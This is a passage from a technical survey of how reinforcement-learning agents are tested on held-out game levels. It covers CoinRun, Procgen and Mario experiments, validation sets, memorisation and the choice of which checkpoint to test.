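The ratios of 1.5 and 15 apply only if the researcher draws the level at random. The success rates of 66.6 and 97.8 percent are averages over all levels, and a hand-picked level can be much easier or harder than average. On the fifth level of Missile Command, both good and bad agents always pass, so a pass provides no evidence.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) includes a useful example from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Two of the training methods it compares, PLR and ACCEL, had these solve rates on hand-designed levels:

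| Level | PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 60% | 96% |
| 12 | 0% | 29% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% |

A researcher who tested only on level 1 would conclude that both methods generalise perfectly, while testing only on level 7 would show a clear advantage for ACCEL, and testing only on level 15 would suggest that neither method generalises at all. Before the results are known, these levels all look like reasonable tests.

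There can be good reasons to pick a level by hand. Stage 3-3 resembles several training stages, which makes it a sensible test for memorisation, but the result supports a conclusion only about stage 3-3, not about new Mario stages in general. Kirk and colleagues warn that a method developed against a single test level may work on that level but not on similar ones.

Nichol and colleagues combined the two approaches by using their knowledge of the game to decide what kind of level to hold out and then choosing levels of that kind at random. Where a random draw is impractical, researchers can at least fix a selection rule before seeing any results, as Lehmann did by holding out alternate levels.

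### Rotating the held-out level

Researchers with a small set of levels can get more results by rotating the held-out level. They train an agent on all the levels but one, test it on the missing level, and repeat from an untrained network until each level has been held out once. Statisticians call this leave-one-out cross-validation. For Super Mario Bros., it would produce 32 zero-shot results instead of one, each from an agent trained on the other 31 levels.

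Rotation works best alongside the same control as for stage 3-3, an agent trained on every level. For each level j, researchers can then calculate

$$D_j = R(\pi_{\text{all}}, j) - R(\pi_{-j}, j)$$

where R is the expected return, π_all is the policy trained on all levels and π_−j is the policy trained without level j. Both terms come from the same level, so a large difference reflects practice on that level and not simply its difficulty.

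The main drawback of rotating the held-out level is the amount of training it requires. Teoh and colleagues gave each algorithm five Mario training runs, totalling 15 million steps. Repeating this for each of the 32 possible held-out stages would take 480 million steps per algorithm. A full rotation of the Sonic benchmark would require 58 separate training runs of hundreds of millions of steps each.

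Holding out several levels at a time requires fewer training steps. Eight groups of four Mario stages would need 120 million steps for each algorithm, a quarter of the number needed to hold out each stage separately, and the agents would still train on 28 stages. However, the grouping affects what the test measures. In Sonic, holding out one act at a time leaves the zone's other acts in training, while holding out a whole zone also removes most of its textures and objects.

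Rotation measures a training method's average performance rather than any one agent's, because each round produces a different agent. The results are also not independent, since any two Mario agents in a full rotation share 30 of their 31 training stages. This makes the usual formula for the margin of error only a rough guide. Although rotation covers every level of the game, hand-made levels are not a random sample of the levels a designer might make next.

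### Keeping separate levels for tuning

Researchers usually train an agent more than once, trying different network sizes, learning rates and training times, and keep what works. If they choose these settings based on performance on the held-out levels, those levels influence the agent even though it never trained on them.

The bias can be large. Suppose 25 settings are equally good, but chance shifts each one's measured success rate independently, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The setting that scores highest will appear, on average, about 10 points better than it really is.

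Farebrother and colleagues ran a search of this kind on Freeway to choose the strength of two regularisation methods, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. They chose a combination partly for its evaluation scores. These settings improved the zero-shot score on all three Freeway variants, in one case from 0.2 to 5.8. Among the six variants of other games, the score rose on four and fell on two, mostly by less than it varied between runs. Regularisation may suit Freeway better than the other games, but the Freeway scores alone are not enough to rule out that the search favoured settings that happened to do well there.

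A third set of levels, called validation levels, remedies this problem. The agent learns on the training levels, the researchers make every choice using the validation levels, and they run the final agent on the test levels only once. Researchers can also use the validation levels to decide when to stop training. This would have mattered in Freeway, where scores on two of the unseen variants rose at first and then fell as the agent became more specialised.

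If a game has only 32 levels, adding a validation set might mean training on 20, validating on six and testing on six. The agent then has fewer levels to learn from, and scores on six levels are noisy. Researchers can instead tune on one game and report results on others, which leaves all the levels of the other games for training and testing. Farebrother and colleagues tuned on Freeway, so their results on Breakout, Hero and Space Invaders are more convincing than those on Freeway.

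Held-out levels can also leak into training through other data. Before reinforcement learning, Shi and colleagues trained their model on about 5,000 frames from walkthrough videos, with descriptions and suggested actions written by another model. The frames came from all ten levels, including the five they later used as unseen levels. The leak probably had little effect, because this first stage did not measurably improve performance even on the levels used for reinforcement learning. But the model had already seen frames from the five held-out levels, so the test was not strictly zero-shot.

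## CoinRun: how many training levels an agent needs

With a level generator, researchers can make as many training and test levels as they like, so holding out levels for testing doesn't shrink the training set. Cobbe and colleagues wrote CoinRun for this kind of test and used it to measure how an agent's success on new levels changes as its training set grows from 100 levels to about 2 million.

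### The game

CoinRun is a simplified platform game in the style of Sonic. The character starts at the far left of the level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. An episode ends when the character dies, reaches the coin or has taken 1,000 steps. A perfect player needs 50 to 500 steps to reach the coin, depending on the level.

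The coin is the only source of reward and always has the same value. An agent's average return is therefore its success rate multiplied by a constant, which makes the scores much easier to interpret than distance in Sonic or a hypervolume in Mario. (Because the coin is always at the right-hand end, these scores cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that just runs right.)

Each level seed always produces the same level. The generator first picks one of three difficulty settings with equal probability. The setting affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. There are 2³² possible seeds, or about 4.3 billion, so a randomly drawn test level is very unlikely to have appeared in training.

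The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the character. A single image doesn't show how fast the character is moving, so Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares in the corner to represent its horizontal and vertical speed.

### The experiment

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on eight fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and on an unbounded set that supplied a new level for every episode. Every agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps. The researchers repeated the experiment five times, with new training sets each time, so that the results would not depend on one unusual set.

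They also compared two neural networks. Nature-CNN, which DQN had made standard for Atari games, is a small network with three convolutional layers, and IMPALA-CNN is deeper.

Episodes lasted about 100 steps on average, according to Cobbe and colleagues' announcement of the work, so each training run contained roughly 2.6 million episodes. An agent therefore attempted each level about 26,000 times when it trained on 100 levels, and about 160 times when it trained on 16,000.

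Each score is an average over 10,000 episodes. For the held-out scores, the researchers drew a level at random for every episode, which keeps the margin of error from the choice of levels below one percentage point. These are the success rates, in percent, for seven of the nine set sizes:

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, held-out | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, held-out |
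|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

### What the scores mean

The IMPALA agents' generalisation gap shrinks from 33 percentage points with 100 training levels to 13 with 1,000, 2 with 4,000 and almost nothing with 16,000. Their training scores barely change, so those scores alone don't show that the agent trained on 100 levels fails 15 times as many new levels as the agent trained on 16,000.

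The bottom row is a check on the test itself. An agent that never meets the same level twice can't memorise individual levels, so its gap should be close to zero. It is for both networks, which suggests that the training and held-out levels are equally hard.

The two networks perform almost equally on new levels when trained on few levels, but their results diverge as the training set grows. IMPALA-CNN trained on 500 levels solves more new levels than Nature-CNN trained on 4,000. The number of training levels an agent needs in CoinRun therefore depends on its network, even when the learning algorithm and training budget are the same.

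The shrinking gap is also slightly misleading for Nature-CNN. Its gap falls by 31 points between 100 and 16,000 training levels, with 21 points coming from better play on new levels and 10 from worse play on the training levels. Even when trained on unlimited levels, it fails about one level in ten. These failures reflect underfitting, since there is no fixed set of levels to memorise.

Agents trained on only 100 levels solve two-thirds of new ones. Memorising the training levels would not be enough to do this, so part of what they learned must transfer to new levels. How much skill this takes is less clear, because a third of all levels come from the easiest setting, and an agent might clear many of those by running right and jumping often. The score of an agent that presses random buttons would provide a baseline.

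The 33-point gap may include more than memorisation in the sense of level recognition. Both sets of levels come from the same generator, so the gap must come mostly from having practised on those 100 levels. But practice can help in two ways. The agent may recognise a level and play a response specific to it, or it may have learned to handle the obstacle arrangements themselves, but only those that occur in its 100 levels. Adding levels would fix both problems, so we can't tell them apart from the curve.

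### Mazes and larger platform levels

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more games and added memory to the IMPALA network so that the agent could keep track of where it had been.

RandomMazes generates square mazes between 3 and 25 cells wide. The agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it and has 500 steps to find the goal. With 1,000 training mazes, agents solved 92.1 percent of those mazes and 68.1 percent of new ones. With 16,000, the scores were 99.2 and 87.5 percent, a gap of almost 12 points. The CoinRun gap had practically vanished with that many training levels, but the maze gap disappeared only at about 128,000.

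This is far more than the 1,000 to 10,000 mazes that were enough in the experiments by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues. The two kinds of maze differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show why one needs more levels, but a game's simple appearance is a poor guide to how many levels it requires. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that having to use memory made generalisation harder.

In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins lie scattered across platforms patrolled by monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. The game is much harder than CoinRun, with larger levels in which the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps, so Cobbe and colleagues trained for 2 billion steps. These are the average returns over three training runs:

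| Training levels | Return on training levels | Return on held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unbounded | 16.0 | 15.9 |

As the number of training levels grows, the training return first falls, as one would expect if 100 levels are easier to memorise than 1,600, and then rises again. The training accuracy of image classifiers, by contrast, usually falls as the training set grows, because there are more examples to fit.

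Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an "implicit curriculum". Some generated levels are much easier than others, and an agent can succeed on these early in training. If it learns a general skill there, such as timing a jump over a monster, it survives longer in harder levels and can learn more from them. Memorising the easy levels does not help it in the harder ones. A larger training set makes the agent more likely to learn general skills, so it improves on its training levels too. Cobbe and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the figures. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) found the same rise in many games of the Procgen suite.

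The table also shows that an agent can benefit from more levels even after the gap has nearly closed. At 6,400 levels the gap is only 0.3, but agents with unlimited levels score 40 percent more on held-out levels. Even those agents could still improve with more training, since one trained for about 6 billion steps, three times the budget, reached an average of 20.

### Narrowing the gap without more levels

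When researchers can't get more levels, they can try to make memorisation harder or less rewarding. Cobbe and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in CoinRun, always with 500 training levels and the IMPALA network.

Four of the methods came from image classification. L2 regularisation penalises large weights in the network, and dropout switches off random parts of it during training. Data augmentation covered random rectangles of the image with blocks of colour. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch. All four improved performance on new levels, though dropout helped less than L2 regularisation. Combining L2 regularisation, augmentation and batch normalisation was only slightly better than using the best of the three alone, which suggests that they address much the same problem.

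The other two methods added randomness. In one, the game sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. In the other, the learning algorithm gave the agent a larger bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out. Either method helped more than any of the four from image classification, probably because random actions push the character off its practised route, so a response that works only at one exact moment earns less reward. Cobbe and colleagues had little success combining randomness with the other methods, and did not know why.

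The ranking is not quite like-for-like, because the agents with added randomness learned more slowly and so were trained for 512 million steps, while those with L2 regularisation were trained for 256 million.

The choice of network also matters. With the same 500 training levels, replacing Nature-CNN with IMPALA-CNN raised the success rate on new levels by almost 10 percentage points, and a larger version of IMPALA-CNN did better still.

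### Mario with up to 50,000 levels

These experiments date from 2018 and 2019, and their numbers are specific to the networks and training budgets of the time. In 2026, Arimura and colleagues studied the same question in Mario, again with PPO agents that learned only by playing. They generated four training sets and tested the agents on 1,000 other levels.

They also varied the reward. All agents received 1 point for each new stretch of 16 tiles and 5 points for winning. The "runner" received nothing else. The "killer" got an extra 2.5 points for each enemy killed, up to a limit in each stretch, and the "collector" got 2.5 for each coin or power-up. These are the percentages of held-out levels that they won:

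| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

A level counted as won if any of ten attempts succeeded, which is a more lenient measure than the CoinRun success rate. Even so, agents trained on 100 levels did far worse here than in CoinRun. The choice of test levels may explain part of the difference, since Arimura and colleagues kept only those with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies.

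Arimura and colleagues summarise the trend using the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). On average, a tenfold increase in training levels multiplied the odds by 3.7 for the runner, 2.8 for the killer and 4.3 for the collector. But the runner had almost stopped improving by 10,000 levels, while the collector was still improving at 50,000.

With 50,000 training levels, the collector's win rate was about 21 percentage points higher than that of the runner, which was rewarded only for advancing and winning. This is surprising at first, because coins distract from reaching the goal. Perhaps the extra rewards taught the collector to control Mario more precisely, or to spend longer in each part of a level. Whatever the reason, the number of levels an agent needs depends on what it is rewarded for, even within one game.

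### Why the killer got worse

The killer's win rate fell by 14 points when its training set grew from 10,000 to 50,000 levels, which left about a fifth as many training steps for each level. Arimura and colleagues suggest that this may have been too little practice for the killer's riskier style of play.

This can't be a general effect of visiting each level less often, because the best CoinRun agents met every level once. *DeliveryGym* (2026), which trains agents to plan deliveries in simulated cities, also kept the amount of practice fixed while increasing the number of city maps from one to eight. Income on the evaluation maps rose by 61 percent overall, and by 14 percent with the last doubling. If Arimura and colleagues are right, the problem must come from combining few visits with a style of play that is hard to learn.

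A larger training set can also hurt performance because its parts interfere with each other. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a pool of 200 environments to train models that take in images and text. With the computing budget fixed, adding types of environment sometimes lowered performance. The researchers compared the changes that different environments would make to the network and found that some pointed in opposite directions, so learning one task partly undid what the model had learned from another.

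Their environments are different tasks, not levels of one game, so they should conflict more than Mario levels do. Still, a killer might learn to charge at enemies in one level and then die doing so in another. Scores on the training levels would help to test for this, but Arimura and colleagues report this comparison only for held-out levels. If scores fell on both sets, that would suggest too little practice or interference, and training the killer for longer on the same 50,000 levels could help to show which.

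Zhu and colleagues also found that the choice of environments mattered more than their number. Training on the full pool raised scores by an average of 43 percent over the original models, and training on 30 environments sampled across the pool's existing categories raised them by 45 percent. A set of 30 selected to cover many abilities with little overlap or conflict raised them by 96 percent. A count of training levels can also be misleading if the generator keeps producing near-copies. Arimura and colleagues acknowledge that they varied the number of levels without measuring how diverse they were.

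### Training on a single level

The extreme case is an agent trained on only one level. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied this case with racing drones in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, where the equivalent of a level is a track, defined by the position and angle of its gates. They trained some policies on one track each and another policy on many generated tracks, then tested them in simulation on 40 unseen tracks. A run succeeded if the drone completed at least one lap without crashing.

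The policies trained on one track succeeded in 0.0 percent of runs, against 69.8 percent for the policy trained on many. However, the policy trained on many tracks took about 15 percent longer to fly a lap than the single-track policies did on their own tracks.

To find out what a specialist had learned, Green and colleagues added a gate to its training track, directly on the path it already flew. The drone did not need to change course, but it became unstable and crashed after passing through the new gate. They also tested a specialist on another track, where it turned the wrong way at the first gate, in the direction its training track had required. They conclude that these policies had in effect memorised a single trajectory.

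The drone's policy evidently responded to what it observed, but its responses worked only for the sequence of observations it had met in training. The policy receives the positions of the next two gates as input, and the extra gate changed that input. A drone that only replayed stored commands would have flown on as if the extra gate were not there.

The same experiments suggest that a fairly small number of tracks can help a lot. On Green and colleagues' score, which combines success with speed, the specialists scored 0.0003 and a policy trained on a fixed set of 96 tracks scored 0.100. Replacing tracks about 3,000 times during training, whenever progress on one had levelled off, raised this by only 10 percent. Adding L2 regularisation, one of the methods that had helped in CoinRun, brought the score to 0.165. The first 96 tracks probably helped so much because the policy received the gate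 positions directly and had no scenery to memorise.

Training on one setting doesn't always fail so completely. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots in one physical setting and tested them in 100 others, with different masses and different friction or gravity. On a pole-balancing task, agents trained on one setting had an average return of 527, compared with 907 for agents trained on 26. The task and its layout stayed the same, so much of the original behaviour could still work.

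### Agents that start with prior knowledge

Apart from those in *DeliveryGym* and the models trained by Zhu and colleagues, all the agents so far in this section began as randomly initialised networks and had to learn everything about their game from its training levels. A pretrained model may need far fewer levels. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, on 22 puzzle games with about 210 fixed levels in total. In each game, the player draws a path across a grid and has to discover the rules that make a path valid.

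On 17 private test games whose rules had never appeared in this training, the trained model's score for the first five levels rose from 2.1 to 5.4 out of 100. That is still very low, but memorised solutions to the training levels could not have produced the improvement.

Ning and colleagues also tested the model on new levels of four training games. In one game, the average number of levels completed rose from 1.2 to 6.4 on the training set and from 0.8 to 5.9 on the alternate set. They conclude that more levels per game are unnecessary and that more varied rules would be more useful. The evidence for this is thin, because the alternate set appears to replace only two of that game's ten levels, and in the game with the most replacements (six), training made little difference on either set.

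## Procgen: the standard protocol and what it revealed

CoinRun is a single game, and the maze experiments had already suggested that other games need different numbers of training levels. Cobbe and colleagues therefore followed CoinRun with Procgen, a suite of 16 games, each with a level generator, and proposed a common procedure for training agents and testing them on new levels. Researchers still use this procedure, and many published held-out scores are based on its conventions.

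### The games

The games, which include CoinRun, resemble simple arcade games. In StarPilot, the player flies a spaceship and dodges enemy fire. In FruitBot, a robot collects fruit and avoids other objects. In Heist, the player gathers coloured keys in a maze, opens the matching locks and steals a gem. The generator sets each level's layout and artwork, and when and where objects appear.

Every game gives the agent a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and a choice of 15 actions, so researchers can train the same network on all of them. Procgen's version of CoinRun no longer shows the character's speed in the corner of the image, which makes the game much harder than the original.

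The games are deterministic. Even the enemies' movements in Chaser, a game like Pac-Man, depend only on the level seed and what has happened so far. A sequence of actions that clears a level once will therefore clear it every time. In ordinary training, however, the levels come in random order, so an agent would have to recognise the level to use a stored sequence, as in the Mario experiment.

### The protocol

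The test of generalisation has five steps:

1. Choose a difficulty setting. "Hard" is the default, and "easy" needs about an eighth of the computing power.
2. Fix a set of training levels, 200 on easy or 500 on hard.
3. Train a separate agent for each game, usually with PPO, for 25 million steps on easy or 200 million on hard.
4. Test the agents zero-shot on unseen levels, and average the returns for each game.
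5. Convert the results to a common scale and average them over the 16 games.

Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 training levels because agents begin to generalise at around that number. The standard test therefore measures how well a method generalises from few levels, and a large gap between training and test scores does not mean the method would fail with more levels.

On the easy setting, the Procgen agent trains for an average of 125,000 steps per level, not far above the 97,000 per stage in the Mario experiment. But it has about eight times as many total steps as the Mario agent in which to learn any skill that works across levels.

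OpenAI's training code can measure both scores during training by giving half of the parallel workers unseen levels. Keshari (2026) audited twelve Procgen codebases in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* and found that such test workers contribute nothing to the learning.

### Keeping training and test levels apart

Two settings determine which levels an agent can meet: "start_level" is the lowest seed, and "num_levels" is the number of levels, with zero meaning no limit. Researchers have used several combinations:

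| Purpose | start_level | num_levels | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, easy | 0 | 200 | 0 to 199 |
| Training, hard | 0 | 500 | 0 to 499 |
| Testing on the full range | 0 | 0 | All |
| Testing above the easy training set | 200 | 0 | 200 and up |
| Testing on a fixed set | 1000 | 100 | 1000 to 1099 |

The original protocol tests on the full range of levels, including the training levels. According to *Do evalution levels appear in training phase?*, a forum thread for a Procgen competition, every game has 2³² levels, the same number as the original CoinRun. With 200 training levels, a randomly drawn test level has about a 1 in 21 million chance of being one of them.

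In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead started their test levels at seed 200, which rules out even this small overlap. The same setting would be a mistake on hard difficulty, where seeds 200 to 499 belong to the training set. Keshari used the fixed set of 100 levels, which makes it easy to compare agents on the same levels but leaves more uncertainty about how they would perform on other levels.

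Some Procgen scores are measured on the training levels. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), a study of parallel training, reports results for all 16 games on the 200 levels the agents trained on. A score can be evidence of generalisation only if the seeds that produced it were held out from training.

### One scale for sixteen games

The games award very different numbers of points, so Cobbe and colleagues convert each return R to a normalised return:

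$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

R_min is the return of an agent trained with the screen blanked out. For most of the games, R_max is the highest possible return. For StarPilot and FruitBot, where a realistic maximum is hard to calculate, R_max is the score of a PPO agent after 8 billion training steps. A normalised return of 0 means the agent did no better than one trained without seeing the screen, and 1 means perfect or nearly perfect play.

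Heist on the easy setting has an R_min of 3.5 and an R_max of 10. After 25 million steps, Keshari's agents had an average return of 6.94 on their training levels and 3.00 on held-out levels:

$$\frac{6.94 - 3.5}{10 - 3.5} \approx 0.53 \qquad\qquad \frac{3.00 - 3.5}{10 - 3.5} \approx -0.08$$

An episode of Heist gives a reward of either 10 or 0, so these agents stole the gem on about 69 percent of training levels and 30 percent of new ones. An agent that cannot see the screen does slightly better than 30 percent, so the normalised return on new levels is below zero and the success rate there is not a sign of partial generalisation.

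In the earlier CoinRun experiments, agents trained on only 100 levels solved two-thirds of new ones, but much of that success probably required little skill. In Procgen's version of CoinRun, R_min is 5 and reaching the coin is worth 10, so an agent that sees nothing reaches the coin on about half of all levels. On that scale, a success rate of two-thirds is a normalised return of only 0.33. The comparison is rough because the two versions of CoinRun differ.

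### How many levels the games needed

Cobbe and colleagues then repeated the CoinRun experiment across the suite. They trained PPO agents on the hard setting for 200 million steps, using sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and four training runs for each set size. In almost all the games, agents trained on small sets did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels, 20 times the size of the standard training set.

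They also tried the opposite extreme, training an agent on a single difficult level in each of eight games, including CoinRun, Maze and Heist. The agents failed to memorise even that one level, and after 200 million steps the average return was zero in all eight games. Random actions almost never reached the reward, so the agents had no success to reinforce. Adding easier levels would provide some, so a larger training set can fix underfitting as well as memorisation.

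The choice of network again made a large difference. Wider versions of the IMPALA network did better on held-out levels after training on 500 levels, while the small Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train.

### Levels in a fixed order

One experiment in the Procgen paper trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Every episode began on the first level, and the agent moved to the next level each time it completed one. Any failure ended the episode and sent the agent back to the start. The sequence had no end, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any game. Cobbe and colleagues used the easy difficulty setting to make this training more manageable.

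During training, the agents' returns rose, and in most of the games they became competent at the first several levels. For the test, the researchers changed only how the game chose levels, making the choice random. The agents did very badly, and Cobbe and colleagues concluded that they had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

This is unusually clear evidence of memorisation because it rules out several other explanations. The agents had learned to complete their early training levels, so they were not underfitting. The same generator made the training and test levels, so the test did not introduce new rules or types of enemy. Neither the games nor the algorithm prevents generalisation, since PPO agents generalise in these games when they train on enough different levels.

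However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of level order. An agent that starts every episode on level 1 gets the most practice there and must clear 14 levels to reach level 15. It therefore learns from fewer than about 20 levels, and mostly from the first few. Cobbe and colleagues did not test an agent that met the same levels in random order, which might have done almost as badly on new ones.

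The agents probably did not memorise a list of button presses either, although the fixed order would have allowed such a list to work. Cobbe and colleagues' standard agent sees one image at a time and has no memory, so it cannot count its steps. If the screen went black, its action probabilities would be the same at every step. It can still reproduce a memorised route if each familiar image triggers an action that leads to the next familiar image. On a new level, the first unfamiliar image can disrupt this sequence.

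Ordinary Atari training is similar. The agent is usually tested on the same game from the same starting point, reaches later stages only by surviving earlier ones, and starts again when it runs out of lives. Its score could therefore rise because it is learning to play or because it is memorising a little more of a familiar route. Super Mario Bros. has the same structure if the agent always starts at stage 1-1, which Teoh and colleagues avoided by drawing stages at random.

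### Small gaps between poor scores

In some Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues found a fairly small gap after training on 500 levels only because the agents played badly on both sets. Keshari's results on the easy setting provide examples. These are normalised returns:

| Game | Training steps | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 8 million | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
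| BossFight | 8 million | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| FruitBot | 8 million | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| FruitBot | 25 million | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Heist | 8 million | 0.14 | −0.10 | 0.24 |
| Heist | 25 million | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.61 |

The first three gaps are almost the same size, but only the FruitBot agents had learned to play well. The CoinRun and BossFight agents were barely better than agents that cannot see, so they had little skill that could fail to transfer.

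In Heist, the gap more than doubled between the shorter and longer runs. Nearly all of the increase came from better play on the training levels, while the held-out score hardly moved. The agents had never shown any ability to generalise, so the wider gap does not mean that the longer run damaged it. In FruitBot, by contrast, the held-out score fell as the training score rose. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training time may not be the only cause of these changes.

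### Recent held-out scores

Since the original paper, researchers have raised held-out scores considerably without adding training levels. The results below all use the easy setting, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps. Each is an interquartile mean, like the overall Mario scores. The last two rows come from *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026).

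| Agent | Source | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Original PPO agent, as a baseline | Chen and colleagues | 0.27 |
| Stabilised Q-learning | Chen and colleagues | 0.39 |
| PPO with IMPALA, best version | Trumpp and colleagues | 0.53 |
| PPO with Impoola, best version | Trumpp and colleagues | 0.67 |

Chen and colleagues improved on the original agent by switching to Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each action, and adding several measures to stop those estimates from growing out of control. Trumpp and colleagues scored higher still (third row) with PPO and the same basic type of network as the original, though they made the network at least twice as wide and used somewhat different training settings. A new method can therefore look impressive against the 2019 baseline and still score lower than a well-tuned version of it.

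Trumpp and colleagues mainly studied image size. They rewrote Procgen to draw the same scene at resolutions from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels, and trained agents on all 16 games with five training runs each. Higher resolution hardly helped the IMPALA network. Its convolutional layers produce a grid of features, and the next layer has a separate weight for every feature at every position in the grid. At 96 by 96 pixels, this layer contained 80 percent of the weights in one version of the network.

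Impoola replaces the grid with each feature's average over the whole image (global average pooling), so the next layer stays the same size at any resolution. Its held-out score rose steadily with image size and was best at 112 by 112 pixels. Pooling was a large improvement even at the usual 64 by 64, where the narrowest Impoola network scored about 0.57. The best score for each network is slightly inflated, because Trumpp and colleagues picked it from 15 combinations of width and resolution using held-out results.

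In most versions, the agents scored about 0.9 on their training levels, so the improvement came mainly from better play on new ones. For the widest Impoola network, the gap narrowed from about 0.3 at the lowest resolution to 0.23 at the highest. Part of the original gap may therefore have been due to low image resolution. A blurry image can be enough to identify a familiar level or trigger a practised response, but not to judge where a small projectile is heading in a new level.

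Another of their experiments points to memorisation. When they shrank the layer after IMPALA's feature grid from 256 outputs to 50, scores fell on the training levels but rose on held-out levels, as one would expect if the larger layer had been storing details of particular levels.

A preference for simpler policies may help for the same reason. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) penalised complexity in PPO agents trained on 500 hard levels. Final held-out performance improved in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and agents learned faster in Jumper. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents entirely inside a world model, which had learned from recorded play to generate the game's images. These agents did better on held-out levels of seven Procgen games than the earlier methods they were compared with.

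### Where large gaps remain

Even the best Impoola agents have an average gap of about 0.23, and some games have a much larger one. Heist is the clearest case, with a gap of 0.61 in Keshari's longer runs. The original PPO agents also generalised poorly on Heist, ending with a held-out return of only about 2 out of 10 on the easy setting.

Chen and colleagues name Heist, Maze and Chaser as games that remain difficult for their method. They attribute this to rare rewards and the long series of decisions needed to earn them. This could explain why an agent fails to learn a game at all, but it doesn't fully explain the result on Heist, where Keshari's agents learned to solve most of their training levels and then did no better than a blind agent on new ones. A maze is also easy to memorise in a way that doesn't transfer, because knowing the correct turn at a junction in one maze doesn't help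 an agent choose the correct turn in another.

Low image resolution probably contributes too. The largest levels in Maze are 25 cells wide, which leaves fewer than three pixels per cell in the standard image. Trumpp and colleagues found that higher resolution helped in Maze and Heist, and helped a lot in Dodgeball and StarPilot, where the agent has to track small moving objects. It made little difference in CoinRun, Jumper and Chaser. In Plunder, agents had trouble learning at any resolution, so a low held-out score there is more likely to reflect underfitting than memorisation.

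## Scoring the test: action choice, random play and repeated runs

The Procgen protocol fixes the training levels and the amount of training, but researchers must still choose which saved version of the network to test, how it picks actions, which held-out levels it plays, how often to repeat the test and what to compare the score with. These choices can determine whether an agent appears to have generalised.

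Keshari measured the effect of several of these choices on the same agents. Each agent trained with PPO for 8 million steps on 200 levels of one of eight Procgen games, then played 100 held-out levels. Each game had six training runs, three with the usual IMPALA network and three with a variant that combines image features at several scales. For three of the games, Keshari also trained agents for 25 million steps.

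### Which version of the network to test

Researchers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training, and later checkpoints are not always better. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the return of a typical DQN agent was still fluctuating over its last 20 checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points depending on the task and the version of DQN. The paper's own method fluctuated by at most 0.6. For an agent like DQN, the final checkpoint's score depends partly on when training stops, so an average over the last several checkpoints is more reliable.

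Reporting the best checkpoint inflates the score, just as picking the best of many settings does. In an Atari example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), the algorithm CURL appeared to beat another, DER, but CURL's published scores came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL.

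Choosing the checkpoint on validation levels avoids this bias. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing a checkpoint for PPO agents on seven simulated control tasks. In about 66 percent of comparisons, choosing by extra validation episodes gave a better agent than keeping the last checkpoint. For agents that work in a computer terminal, *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) also chooses each checkpoint on validation tasks and reserves the benchmark for the final score.

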